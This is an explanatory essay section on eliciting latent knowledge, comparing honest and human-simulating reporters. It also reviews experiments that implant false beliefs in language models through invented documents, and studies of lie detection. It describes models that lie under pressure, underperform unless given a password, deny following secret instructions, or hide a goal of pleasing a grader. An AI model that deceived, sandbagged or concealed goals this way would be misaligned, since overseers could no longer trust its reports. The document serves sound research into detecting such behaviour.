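Christiano and colleagues suggest three ways to use such reasons. The simplest is to prefer reporters whose consistency has a short explanation. The explanation for a direct translator might go straight from the predictor's structure to the answers. The explanation for a human simulator would have to cover how that structure produces patterns in the videos and how the simulator turns those patterns into a consistent story. However, a human simulator doesn't have to use the predictor's representation of the diamond, and nobody has shown that the explanation for its consistency is always longer.

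Training could also favor reporters whose consistency comes from facts about the predictor rather than facts about the reporter. This is close to what people want, but Christiano and colleagues didn't know how to define it.

Their third suggestion treats the reason as evidence. Let H be the hypothesis that the predictor and the person are thinking about the same world and that the reporter matches up their ideas correctly. Then

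odds of H after finding the reason = odds before × P(reason | H) / P(reason | a random reporter).

Suppose that only one in a billion possible reporters matches the ideas correctly, and that only one in a trillion wrong reporters would have this kind of reason for being consistent. Finding the reason then makes the odds about 1,000 to 1 that the reporter is right. But suppose the reason is that the reporter searches for answers people will find consistent. Such a search would produce consistent answers whether or not the reporter had matched the ideas correctly, so finding it would leave the odds close to the original one in a billion.

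Christiano and colleagues use the example of a chair to show why it matters what explains an observation. A chair looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05. Normally that is because nothing has happened to it, but someone may have replaced it with a carefully chosen copy. Both explanations fit the same video, and people want to know which one is correct. They might not need to know how the swap happened, only that the ordinary explanation no longer holds.

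The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* develops this idea into a strategy of finding the normal reason that the diamond appears on camera, then checking whether that reason still applies in a new case. Even a replica that matched the diamond atom for atom would fail this test. A diamond normally keeps its shape because small disturbances are too weak to rearrange its atoms. A thief who swaps it for the replica causes a huge disturbance, and the atoms end up in the same arrangement only because the thief made sure they would.

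The Center thinks it plausible to define the diamond as not stolen if it still appears on camera for the normal reason. People would then examine what causes the predicted video instead of relying on whether the reporter's answers sound consistent. They would still have to decide which parts of the explanation must stay the same. For example, a new lock changes why a thief fails, even though the camera still shows a diamond for the same reason as before.

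## Whether honest translation costs less than simulating people

A check-passing simulator defeats the argument for honesty only if it is cheaper than direct translation. Let T be the cost of translating honestly, H the cost of simulating a person, and c(k) the extra cost of passing *k* consistency checks while simulating. Translation is cheaper only if

T < H + c(k).

Both reporters use the same predictor, so its complexity cancels out. T has no term for the checks because honest answers are already consistent with each other, provided that the checks contain no mistakes and the predictor is consistent. Complexity can be measured in bits of description length or in computation, and the inequality may hold for one measure and fail for the other.

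T can grow as models improve, because a bigger predictor may need a bigger dictionary. H stays roughly constant because people stay the same. It may even fall, since a capable predictor will probably contain a good model of people that a simulator can use. Adding checks affects only c(k), so the hope that honest translation is simpler depends on whether c(k) keeps growing.

Suppose a simulator takes 1,000 bits and needs a 50-bit patch for each check, while a general procedure for finding consistent answers takes 3,000 bits. Beyond 60 checks, the procedure is shorter than the combined patches, so c(k) stays at 3,000 bits however many checks people add. A 3,500-bit translator is shorter than the patched simulator after 50 checks. A 10,000-bit translator never becomes the shorter reporter, because the simulator and the procedure together take only 4,000 bits.

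c(k) probably levels off when measured in description length, because people write the checks and the simulator already has a model of people, so it doesn't need to store a list. It is less clear whether c(k) levels off when measured in computation. It does so only if the simulator can find people's mistaken expectations using something much smaller than the predictor, such as the intermediate model in the example from Christiano and colleagues.

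People could try to raise H instead. Christiano suggested in 2021 that AI helpers might design sensors so ingenious that a simulator would have to model the helpers as well as the people. If the helpers were as complex as the model in training, H might grow as fast as T. But he suspected that a simulator could leave out most of the detail, for example by using itself as a stand-in for the helpers.

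A reporter might also build a coherent fabrication from the truth, by translating honestly and then replacing each report of a theft with a story about a thief who lost his nerve. Its complexity is T + *e*, where *e* is the complexity of the edit, so a preference for simple reporters does not favour it over honesty. But *e* can be tiny. Adding a "not" to every answer takes so few bits that a handful of mistakes in the training answers could outweigh them. The sum also assumes that the reporter works out the whole truth before changing it, which may not hold when computation is limited.

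### The length of the dictionary

A direct translator seems at first to be a shorter program than a human simulator. The simulator needs a person's concepts, the relationships between them and a method for drawing conclusions, while the translator needs only the location of each concept in the predictor.

The difference is larger for a reporter that answers one kind of question, such as which places contain diamonds. The translator needs only a few concepts, while the simulator still needs most of its model of the person. Even one trustworthy narrow reporter would be useful, because people could require a more general reporter to agree with it.

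But the dictionary may get longer as the predictor grows, while the person being simulated gets no more complex. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that has to report how many people are in a room. The dictionary is fairly short if the predictor represents the room as solid objects, but it may be longer for molecules, longer again for atoms, and longer still for physical fields. This series can't continue forever, because the physical world has finite complexity, but other mismatches between the predictor's concepts and ours could also lengthen the dictionary.

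A more exact example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead and change according to three fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. People see only the number of live cells in each large block, and have learned to recognise seven kinds of object from how those numbers change. One kind has five live cells and moves diagonally.

To find such an object, the translator needs its exact pattern of cells. A pattern in a 3-by-3 square takes at most nine bits to specify, but one in a 100-by-100 square can take 10,000. The simulator only needs the person's rules, and a rule like "moves diagonally" is about as short for a large object as for a small one. If the objects are large enough, the simulator is therefore the shorter program. It may also be faster, because the translator has to compare every cell with the pattern.

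There may be ways to shorten the dictionary. If the predictor represents the world as quarks, a reporter could specify only that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly and occur in the Earth's mantle, and leave training to find an arrangement of quarks that fits. A few such facts might be enough to single out diamonds, but they may also fit "whatever people would take for a diamond". This approach would need a simple way to exclude that reading, and Christiano and colleagues did not know whether one exists.

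### The work behind an answer

In an online discussion of Christiano's 2020 argument, one participant said that the dishonest policy, which simulates people, first works out what is true and then decides what to say, while an honest policy would skip the second step. Another participant replied that honest reporters also have a second step, because they must choose which true things to mention, how precisely and with what caveats, so both policies have to work out something about what the trainer wants to hear. The second participant guessed that the honest policy would usually be faster because it has fewer answers to choose from, but wasn't sure.

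The reply works best for open questions, such as "What happened last night?" If people ask whether the diamond is on the pedestal and accept only yes or no, an honest reporter doesn't have to choose which facts to include. But the original objection also has a flaw, because the predictor works out what is going on whichever reporter people attach to it. The reporter then has to either put that result into human terms or predict what a person would conclude from the video, and neither is obviously less work.

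Christiano and colleagues suggested that translation might take less computation than simulating a person. A human simulator has to reconstruct a person's whole view of the situation to answer even one question, while a translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made. A bigger predictor makes more of these inferences in advance, so this advantage might grow with the predictor's size. But if the predictor has 10 trillion internal variables, the translator might have to read a great many of them to answer almost any question.

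Whether translation takes less computation depends on how hard it is to reach the conclusions a person would. If a simulator could do this exactly and with little computation, the amount it needed would stay the same while the translator's grew. Some inferences, such as decrypting a message, are far too hard for that, but this example doesn't help the translator because the predictor can't decrypt the message either. Training would need questions that are hard to answer from the video but easy for a reporter that knows what happened, and people would have to know the right answers. Christiano and colleagues had no general method for writing such questions and would have relied on highly skilled people to invent them.

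They also considered counting the predictor's work as part of the reporter's. A reporter's total would then include all the computation needed to reach the variables it reads, plus its own. Suppose the predictor works forward in time, so it computes the theft long before it computes whether the fake screen will rip. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the simulator needs the predictor to reach the end of the video before it can work out what people will see.

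A shortcut defeats this penalty. Suppose a skilled thief first tampers with the camera so that it will always show a safe diamond, and will go through with the theft only if nobody can detect it. After the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though it may still be stolen. A reporter can save time by answering "yes" once it knows that either the diamond will stay or people will think it has stayed. The direct translator has to wait until it knows whether the diamond will stay. A slightly dishonest reporter can therefore use less computation than an honest one, even though editing a finished translation always adds computation.

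Such a reporter might still contain a direct translator that people could extract. If people knew the reporter's shortcuts, they could search for a translator that scored well when combined with those shortcuts. Christiano and colleagues thought it was plausible that they could improve the penalties enough for bad reporters to typically take this form, but they put the chance below 50 percent.

### Making honesty pay for itself

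Earlier in 2021, Christiano had proposed a way to compensate for a long dictionary. A model that predicts people well already contains a lot of information about how they use language. A simulator can use this information while adding little to its length, but an honest reporter has to specify the same information again in its dictionary. Christiano wanted the model to specify the dictionary first and then use it to shorten its description of people.

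His model has one world model and two outputs, called heads. The honest head translates what the world model has worked out, and the simulating head looks up what a person would answer. People choose training questions that they can answer correctly, so the two heads should give the same answers to those questions.

For illustration, he supposed that the world model takes N bits, where N is a trillion, the honest head takes 10,000 and the simulating head takes 1,000. If training simply favours short descriptions, it favours the simulator, whose N + 1,000 bits are 9,000 fewer than the honest model's N + 10,000.

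Christiano's scheme specifies the model in two stages:

1. Specify half of the world model and both heads, but nothing yet about how people answer questions. This takes N/2 + 11,000 bits.
2. Specify the other half, including how people answer questions, but consider only versions in which the two heads agree on the training questions.

The restriction in the second stage saves bits by leaving fewer versions to choose from. Picking one item from 1,024 takes ten bits, for example, but if only one in eight is eligible, 128 remain and seven bits are enough. Suppose that only one in 2^10,000 possible descriptions of people would have them use language correctly. Requiring agreement then saves 10,000 bits, and the total is

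(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000.

The model with both heads now costs the same as the simulator.

This result assumes that a random description of people is no more likely to get language right than a random dictionary of the same kind. If one description in 2^6,000 got it right, the saving would be only 6,000 bits, and the simulator would still have a 4,000-bit advantage. Christiano acknowledged that the assumption could fail. In an extreme case, a world model that simulated the evolution of language would produce competent speakers far more often than random dictionaries would produce correct translations.

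Even if the assumption holds, the scheme can only remove the honest head's disadvantage. The second stage could always force the heads to agree by copying one into the other, which takes no more bits than specifying the honest head did. Agreement can therefore save at most the 10,000 bits already used. Both heads also give the same answers in training, so people still need a reason to trust the honest one.

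Christiano's second step is meant to supply that reason by collecting answers in two ways. In the simple process, a person answers the question directly. In the complex one, people first gather recordings, other people's answers and help from AI systems. A small set of questions contains only cases where the simple process is right. A large set adds some cases where it is wrong and the complex process catches the mistake. The two heads have to agree on the small set, but the first head, which gives the model's answers, also has to get the large set right.

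Suppose that simulating the simple process takes 1,000 bits and simulating the complex one takes 2,000. The main possibilities are then as follows.

| First head | Second head | Total cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Simulates simple process | N + 1,000 |
| Honest | Simulates complex process | N + 2,000 |
| Simulates complex process | Simulates complex process | N + 2,000 |
| Simulates complex process | Simulates simple process | Above N + 1,000, if agreement saves fewer than 1,000 bits |
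| Simulates simple process | Any | Ruled out by the large set |

The honest head now has an advantage, but of at most 1,000 bits in a trillion, and only under what Christiano called a "somewhat-heroic set of assumptions". One assumption is that the complex process is harder to simulate. He hoped AI assistants would make it so, because a model can't easily simulate other models as large as itself.

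### Problems with the accounting

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who worked on the scheme with Christiano, listed its problems in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. He first asked whether the honest head starts at a disadvantage. A world model that includes people should contain a lot of information about language, which the honest head might be able to reuse. Reusing it could be difficult if the model represents people neuron by neuron. If the model represents them as reasoning in language with human biases, the simplest way to reuse their language may be to copy their mistakes too, and the honest head would then behave like the simulating one.

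The calculation also leaves out what it takes to decide which parts of the model belong in which stage. Hubinger called this the bit-splitting problem and had no satisfactory solution.

Another problem is that any rule that excludes many possibilities saves bits in the second stage, not just the rule that the heads must agree. A rival model could omit the honest head and instead require its world model to be internally consistent. The honest model could use that rule too, but the savings might overlap. Suppose consistency alone saved 4,000 of the 10,000 bits needed to offset the honest head. Agreement would then save only 6,000 more, leaving the honest model 4,000 bits behind its rival.

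A rival could also exploit the training data by requiring its world model to predict one part of each training input from another. This could give it much of its knowledge of the world with almost no added complexity. Hubinger considered this probably the most damaging attack on the original scheme.

He tried to prevent it by requiring the heads to agree on all possible inputs. But people can't answer every possible question correctly, so the rule needs an exemption for questions they wouldn't understand. The simplest test for this would use the model's description of people. If it describes people who understand nothing, every question is exempt. The final model must still describe people well enough to fit the training data, but requiring agreement saves bits only if few descriptions satisfy the rule, and with the exemption many very simple ones do. Hubinger named this the "rocks for brains"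 problem and thought it basically fatal to the repaired scheme. A separate test of understanding might take too many bits, though he hoped that people could find a simple way to pick out questions about basic facts.

The repaired scheme also rewards descriptions of people who avoid complicated situations. For example, if nobody in the model ever chooses to live for a million years, the model doesn't have to compute what such a person would say.

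Even a perfect version would deal only with simulators that borrow the predictor's model of people. Later in 2021, Christiano considered a simulator that has its own model of how a person sees the world. The honest reporter then has to specify a dictionary, while the simulator has to specify the person's world model. He thought the world model could well be simpler to specify, since it has to fit the same observations as the predictor, which narrows the options. Christiano and colleagues focused on this kind of simulator in the SmartVault report because they expected it to be the harder problem.

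In that report, Christiano and colleagues also tried to offset the length of the dictionary by using it to shorten the description of the predictor. A dictionary works with very few predictors, so it carries information about the one it fits, whereas a human simulator works with any predictor that outputs video. They therefore considered penalising reporters that work with many predictors. But a simulator could also be made to work with only one predictor, by spot-checking the predictor and giving nonsense answers if it found anything unexpected. The simulator would need a description of that predictor, but this can be very short, as with the three rules of the Game of Life. The starting arrangement of the cells may take much longer to describe, so they did not consider the question fully settled.

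### Concepts that people and models might share

A more optimistic view is that the dictionary will stay short because capable models will share many human concepts. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves conditions under which one mind can be sure that its concepts can be translated into another's.

They consider two agents that make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them using different hidden variables. Each agent's variable must account for everything the observations have in common. For example, measurements in two distant parts of a gas are related because the whole gas has the same temperature. For someone who knows the temperature, one measurement reveals nothing more about the other. If Λ is the hidden variable, this condition is

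P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

A variable is a *natural latent* if it also meets a second condition, that either observation alone is enough to determine it:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Temperature roughly meets both conditions, since a good measurement of either part of the gas reveals it.

Wentworth and Lorell proved that if one agent's variable is a natural latent, anyone who knows the other agent's variable can work out the first. This is because both observations carry the information in a natural latent, and the second variable has to account for all the information the observations share.

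They also proved that only natural latents have this guarantee. The second agent could use X₁ itself as its hidden variable, since someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about it from X₂. For the guarantee to hold, the first agent's variable must therefore be a function of X₁. By the same argument, it must be a function of X₂, so it is a natural latent.

The theorem also holds approximately. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then repeats this. The two batches usually give the same result. Either batch determines that result to within about 0.06 bits of uncertainty on average, so, by the theorem, the coin's bias determines it to within about 0.12 bits.

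*What does the natural abstraction framework say about ELK* describes eliciting latent knowledge as one of the main intended uses of this approach. In the vault, X₁ might be tonight's camera picture and X₂ tomorrow's reading from a scale under the pedestal. If the diamond's presence explains everything the picture and the reading have in common, and each alone reveals whether the diamond is there, then any predictor that fully explains the connection between them must contain that information.

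The theorem's conditions are least likely to hold in the hardest ELK cases. After tampering, the picture no longer shows whether the diamond is there. The predictor's and the person's predictions of what the camera will show may also differ, as in the memory-reads example, and then the theorem does not apply.

An approximate guarantee can hide the same problem. If the camera is wrong once in 1,000 cases, whatever it shows, the picture leaves only about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about the diamond. This is much less uncertainty than in the coin example, but all the errors could be thefts.

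The theorem also sets no limit on T. It proves that a translation exists, but that translation could be very long or take enormous computation. Wentworth and Lorell describe the guarantee as "in principle" and acknowledge that agents still have to find out which words refer to which natural latents. Their argument for short translations is less formal. A natural latent contains just the information that two observations share, so a system with limited room to pass information from one to the other will tend to represent that latent. If the predictor represents the diamond's presence explicitly, the dictionary entry for it could be very short.

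Recent comparisons of neural networks give this some support. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence that networks' representations converge as overwhelming, but says researchers disagree about what they converge to. In contrast to Gröger and colleagues, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that networks still agree on the pattern of relationships between items after a correction for chance, both in large-scale structure and among close neighbours. This agreement is generally stronger in more capable models, but much weaker when distances must also match. A dictionary might therefore be short for broad categories and much longer for exact distinctions.

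Learning from text that people wrote also makes language models more likely to share human concepts. But the same text teaches them what people would say, which may lower H as well as T. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* distinguishes between a system that uses human concepts itself and one that only keeps track of "quoted human concepts". A capable model may do both, with one representation of whether the diamond is there and another of whether people think so. Both could be easy to read, in which case sharing human concepts would do little to make the model learn to answer from the first.

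### What gradient training prefers

Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, adjusts a network's numerical weights in small steps that reduce its error. It doesn't compare complete programs by length or running time, so neither version of the inequality exactly predicts which reporter training will produce.

A network usually has a fixed number of weights, so a short rule takes up the same storage as a long one. Designers often encourage simplicity by penalising the sum of the squared weights, but this penalty can rank solutions differently from a count of bits. Suppose a network can do the same job with one weight of 1 or with two weights of 0.5 that add together. The squared penalty is 1 for the single weight and 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for the pair, so it favours spreading the job across more weights. A penalty on the sum of the absolute values is 1 in both cases.

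Hubinger's bit-splitting problem depends on this difference. Christiano had assumed a squared penalty, which favours dividing the model evenly between the two stages. Hubinger pointed out that this benefit disappears with an absolute penalty, and that it is very unclear which penalty, if either, resembles the biases of real networks. Training is somewhat biased towards simplicity even without a penalty, because random weights produce simple behaviour more often than complicated behaviour. But counting bits may not reliably predict whether that bias favours a dictionary or a model of a person.

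A reader of Christiano's proposal objected that "spending bits" makes sense for choosing from a list of possible models, but not for moving gradually through a space of weights. Another participant replied that a squared penalty is equivalent to assuming in advance that the weights follow a bell curve. Larger changes are then less probable, and that improbability can be expressed in bits. Counting bits therefore makes sense for gradient descent too, but the number depends on the width of the curve, which the designers choose.

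Computation fits even less well. Many networks do the same amount of computation for every answer, so a reporter that finds the answer early uses no less of it. As Christiano and colleagues note, a penalty on running time works only if the reporter's weights control how long it runs. Designers would have to let the reporter stop at different points and reward it for stopping sooner.

The network's initial weights also affect which reporter training favours. Christiano treated gradient descent as roughly equivalent to penalising the squared distance between the final weights and the initial ones. A reporter that requires only small changes to the initial network therefore incurs only a small penalty, however long its full description would be. A network that already predicts human writing may need few changes to simulate a person, and may also need few to report the facts it uses to make those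 predictions. Which of the two requires smaller changes can vary from one network to another.

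## Whether models can keep a false picture of the world consistent

A language model can give the same false answer every time without lying. It may be mistaken, as when a thief swaps the diamond for a fake that the predictor doesn't notice. Its developers may have trained it to hold a false belief, for instance with thousands of invented reports that nobody can open the vault at night. But it may also be lying, if it has worked out that the diamond is gone and keeps saying otherwise.

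Only a maintained story requires two accounts of the world. The predictor needs an accurate account to forecast what the camera will show, and the reporter needs a false one to answer questions. A model with a mistaken or implanted belief can use a single account for both.

| | The predictor's conclusion | The reporter's answer | What a consistency check could catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | False | The same | A conflict with the model's other beliefs |
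| Implanted belief | False, because of training | The same | A conflict with true beliefs that training left alone |
| Maintained story | True | Different and false | A slip in the story, or a conflict between the model's answers and its actions |

The hope is that honesty takes less work than lying, because a model that maintains a false story has to keep a second account consistent alongside what it believes. A model that repeats a mistake it believes has only one account to keep consistent, so it is not evidence that lying takes little work. False beliefs implanted in a model are indirect evidence of how much work lying takes, since they show how much has to change before a falsehood fits with the true beliefs around it.

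It is hard to tell a lie from a mistake by looking at a single answer. Ren and colleagues therefore compare a model's answer with those it gives when it has no reason to lie. They ask for these three times directly and, for yes/no questions, twice more indirectly. By this measure, ten well-known models from early 2025 or earlier lied in between 27 percent (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63 percent (Grok 2) of cases designed to tempt them to lie. But a model that told the same false story in every setting would appear to be honestly mistaken.

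### Errors that repeat

A common way to catch a model's errors is to ask the same question several times and distrust the answer if it varies. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the errors this method misses. They compared a model's preferred answer with 15 random samples and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing.

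In tests of nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as small ones, or slightly more. The share of errors that are self-consistent therefore grows with size. For example, if a small model makes 100 errors of each kind, and a large one makes 100 self-consistent errors and 25 others, the share rises from 50 to 80 percent.

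Tan and colleagues then tried several ways of spotting wrong answers from four mid-sized models. They scored each method by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 0.5. The table gives the range of scores across the four models and two question sets.

| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
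| Measure how much the sampled answers differ in meaning | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Ask the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe the model's internal state | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe a second model's internal state as well | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

The first method was bound to fail on self-consistent errors, which by definition never vary. Correct answers sometimes do vary, so they can look more suspicious than the errors.

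A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, trained here on answers that researchers had marked right or wrong. The probes did better than guessing even on self-consistent errors, so the models' internal activity often differed between these errors and right answers. That difference may have reflected uncertainty that didn't show in the models' answers. But the probes may also have picked up signs that a question was hard, which is far less than a separate record of what is true.

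A second model helped because it usually made different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions that Qwen2.5 14B consistently got wrong. Kim and colleagues found much more agreement between models, but they counted only multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong.

Repeating a question in the same words is about the weakest consistency check. A model that has the wrong year for the end of a war will pass this check every time, though a question about how long the war lasted might expose the error. Tan and colleagues didn't rephrase their questions or ask related ones, so their results don't show how many self-consistent errors would survive stronger checks.

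### Training on invented documents

Developers can also give a model a false belief on purpose. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used a method that Anthropic researchers had described earlier that year. An AI writes a detailed description of a world in which a false claim is true. It then writes thousands of documents set in that world, such as news articles and textbook pages, and the developers train another model on them.

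Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, they used 40,000 invented documents mixed with as many ordinary web pages. For comparison, they tried stating the fact in the prompt and editing the parts of the network that seemed to store it.

They measured how deeply a model believed a fact in three ways:

- **Related questions.** A model that had learned to bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, for example, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast its ovens wear out.
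- **Challenges.** Slocum and colleagues told the model that its training had included something false and asked what it actually believed. They also asked it to find errors in a text that contained the false fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns.
- **Internal probes.** They checked whether the model represented the false fact in the way it represented true ones.

Asserting a fact in the prompt worked well on related questions, but the model often abandoned the fact when challenged. Editing the network worked poorly on both kinds of test. Training on documents worked well on both, except with facts that contradicted basic knowledge.

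| Kind of false fact | Example | Result of training on documents |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Took hold, and the strictest probe could not detect it |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join LIV Golf in 2022 | Took hold, and the strictest probe missed three facts out of five |
| Technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly withstood challenges, but the strictest probe detected it |
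| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way when challenged |

An ordinary probe, trained on general true and false statements, classed most of the implanted facts as true and the facts they had replaced as false. Slocum and colleagues ran their strictest probe on one smaller model, in which they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts, and looked for any pattern that separated the true statements from the false ones. They caution that such a pattern does not prove that the model disbelieves the false facts. The invented documents used more words of surprise than ordinary web pages do, which may have set the facts in them apart. When asked whether it had any surprising beliefs, a model often named the implanted one.

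Longer reasoning made little difference. A Qwen model that had learned the false baking temperature generated reasoning that included the common advice of 350°F but still answered 450°F. Across the facts tested, models switched between the true and false claims partway through their reasoning at most 10 percent of the time.

The model with the false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false in a text it was asked to criticise. Anyone comparing the two answers would find the contradiction without knowing any physics.

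### What it takes to make a falsehood fit

If gravity followed an inverse cube law, a year on Earth might have a different length, unless something else kept it the same. A model that believes in this law needs an answer about the length of the year and about many similar questions. This is why Slocum and colleagues started from a detailed description of the false world, which settles some of these questions in advance. Documents that were consistent with the description worked much better than those that weren't, but whether they looked realistic hardly mattered.

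The variety of the documents also mattered. When Slocum and colleagues made the documents more varied but kept their number at 40,000, the model's direct answers about the fact barely changed, but it applied the fact much more often in related tasks. Repeating a claim in training seems to be enough to make a model repeat it, but the training has to show the claim being applied in many settings to change the model's related beliefs.

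Plausible facts usually took hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens (pieces of words). Blatant falsehoods continued to take hold more deeply as more documents were added. For one such falsehood, repeating 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones, with the same amount of training, reduced the rate of belief from 80 to 50 percent. The probability the original model gave to a false fact predicted fairly well how deeply it would take hold.

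A falsehood is harder to implant when it contradicts more of what the model knows, as Yudkowsky's account of entangled truths would suggest. But this difficulty is measured in training text, which developers need to supply only once, and not in the length of a reporter or the work behind each answer. A claim that the diamond is safe tonight also resembles the golf story more than the law of gravity, because nothing in general knowledge rules it out. The evidence against it is in what the predictor has worked out about tonight, and there was no such evidence against the implanted facts.

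*What happens when you train models on false facts*, a small study posted on the forum LessWrong, tested whether training on a false fact also changes related beliefs. It used probes to estimate the probability that two Llama models assigned to various statements before and after training. One false fact was that a new dwarf planet had been discovered, and a related statement was that schools had updated their science curricula. The table shows the change in probability for each false fact and the average change for 20 related statements that should have become more likely.

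| False fact | Smaller model (3B): the fact | Related statements | Larger model (8B): the fact | Related statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong instructions for baking cakes | +0.53 | +0.27 | +0.38 | −0.02 |
| A new dwarf planet | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| The results of sums depend on where you are | +0.21 | +0.10 | +0.54 | +0.16 |

In the larger model, two of the three false beliefs grew stronger while related beliefs stayed about the same or moved slightly in the wrong direction. Consistency checks test for this kind of mismatch. However, some of the beliefs were only loosely linked. For example, the discovery of a dwarf planet doesn't have to change what schools teach. The smaller model adjusted its related beliefs more, but it also wrongly changed unrelated ones.

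Training a model on falsehoods also made the probe separate truths from falsehoods less sharply in general. Before training, the probe gave plain truths an average probability 0.88 higher than plain falsehoods in the larger model. Afterwards the gap was between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on two neutral or truthful sets of documents left the gap almost unchanged, but training on a set of mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75, so unfamiliar material may explain part of the fall.

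### One model for any falsehood

If every falsehood needs its own 40,000 documents, a false account needs more documents as it grows. A model might instead learn a general method for treating any given statement as true. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single model to do this. They paired each training document with the false fact it assumed, marked by a special tag. After training, they put a new fact inside the tag and tested whether the model believed it.

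One of their false facts was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. The model then had to estimate the elevation of Canada's capital, or plan a trip there with the altitude in mind. It counted as believing the false fact only if it used it without mentioning that it came from the prompt.

On simple questions about new facts, the original 8-billion-parameter Qwen model did this 9 percent of the time. Training on 100 other facts raised the rate to 65 percent, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86 percent. The new facts came from the same AI generator as the training facts, which probably helped. Still, the model had learned something general about adopting falsehoods that it could apply to a new one without further training. Training models on one fact at a time also damaged their ability to tell real things from invented ones, such as Hogwarts, while the general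 method mostly preserved it.

The beliefs were shallower than those from training on each fact separately. Sutradhar and Roger had a user ask whether the model was sure, then claim that authoritative sources contradicted it. The model stuck to the false fact less often than models trained on that fact alone. It also did worse with events that happened after its training data ended, because it tended to attribute them to the prompt.

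Sutradhar and Roger checked whether the model kept a separate internal record of the truth. They used a method that translates a network's internal activity into words, and measured how strongly terms such as "false" and "wrong" appeared as the model answered. These terms appeared in the original model when the tag contained a false fact, but hardly at all in the trained model. The trained model therefore seemed to treat the fact as true, at least for the moment. This evidence is indirect, because they had fitted the translation to the original model, and training may have changed how the network represents falsehood.

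### A model that only pretends

A model can also keep up a false story because someone told it to. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes an experiment with the false claim that honey spoils. A Llama model trained on 10,000 invented documents about honey scored between about 48 and 78 percent on four tests of belief, each with up to 50 questions. A model prompted to pretend the claim was true scored 100 percent on all four.

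This result counts against the hope that false stories are hard to maintain. The pretending model still had accurate knowledge of honey, but a short instruction made it answer from a false account. It gave the expected false answer more reliably than the model that had learned the falsehood.

However, the tests were easier to pass than consistency checks because they compared each answer only with the false claim, not with the model's other answers. A model could pass all of them while giving incompatible causes for the spoilage in different answers.

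Slocum and colleagues also told a model to pretend. It did well on direct questions but poorly when told to scrutinise its own reasoning, whereas similar instructions hardly affected the honey story. However, the instructions to pretend and to examine its beliefs conflict, and which one the model follows may depend on the wording. Dropping the pretence when asked therefore doesn't show that the story had become hard to maintain.

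Raising the stakes is another way to tell pretence from belief. The honey experimenter also trained a model on the claim that bleach is a good sports drink, then wrote questions from users about to drink bleach. A model that was only pretending should have warned them. The experimenter did not find the expected difference, but a reader pointed out that the trained model seemed not to have learned the claim well.

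### Lies under questioning

The clearest tests of whether a model can keep up a false story use models that have been shown to know the truth. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude models in five settings. In two, an ordinary Claude model lied under pressure or gave wrong answers to people with harmful aims. For the other three, researchers had trained models to do worse at mathematics unless given a password, to follow secret instructions while denying it, or to hide a goal.

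Wang and colleagues showed each model a transcript of its own replies and asked whether it contained anything false. The models averaged 0.82 at identifying their own lies, on the scale Tan and colleagues used. Extra honesty training on unrelated examples raised this to 0.88. Training a model to lie in one context did not reliably make it defend the lie in another.

Asking a model "did you lie?" later in the same conversation worked less well for catching a false story than quoting the conversation to it as a text to assess. People who want to catch a false story are therefore better off asking in a fresh conversation.

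In the password experiment, Wang and colleagues let the model continue a conversation in which it had solved a problem without the password. It admitted an error in 77 percent of its wrong solutions, but it also reported one in 40 percent of its correct solutions. If half of all the solutions were wrong, only 66 percent of those it called wrong would actually be wrong. The model may also have believed some of its wrong solutions, in which case they were not lies.

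The model's actions contradicted its answers about the secret instructions, which were written in a simple cipher it could read. Given an instruction to arrange its reply as scrolling updates, it wrote its advice as a live news feed, but when asked about such instructions, it denied knowing of any. Because the model followed the instructions, someone who couldn't read the cipher could still test the denial by changing the coded text and seeing whether the style of the replies changed too.

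The model with a hidden goal was the hardest to get honest answers from. It was trained to please an automatic grader, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, and to conceal this. It admitted this in only 10 percent of cases with honesty prompts alone, and in 36 percent after honesty training. However, asking it four times with an honesty prompt produced at least one honest answer about as often as asking once with the best method. A questioner couldn't tell from the answers alone which one was honest, but one confession and three denials would show that something was wrong.

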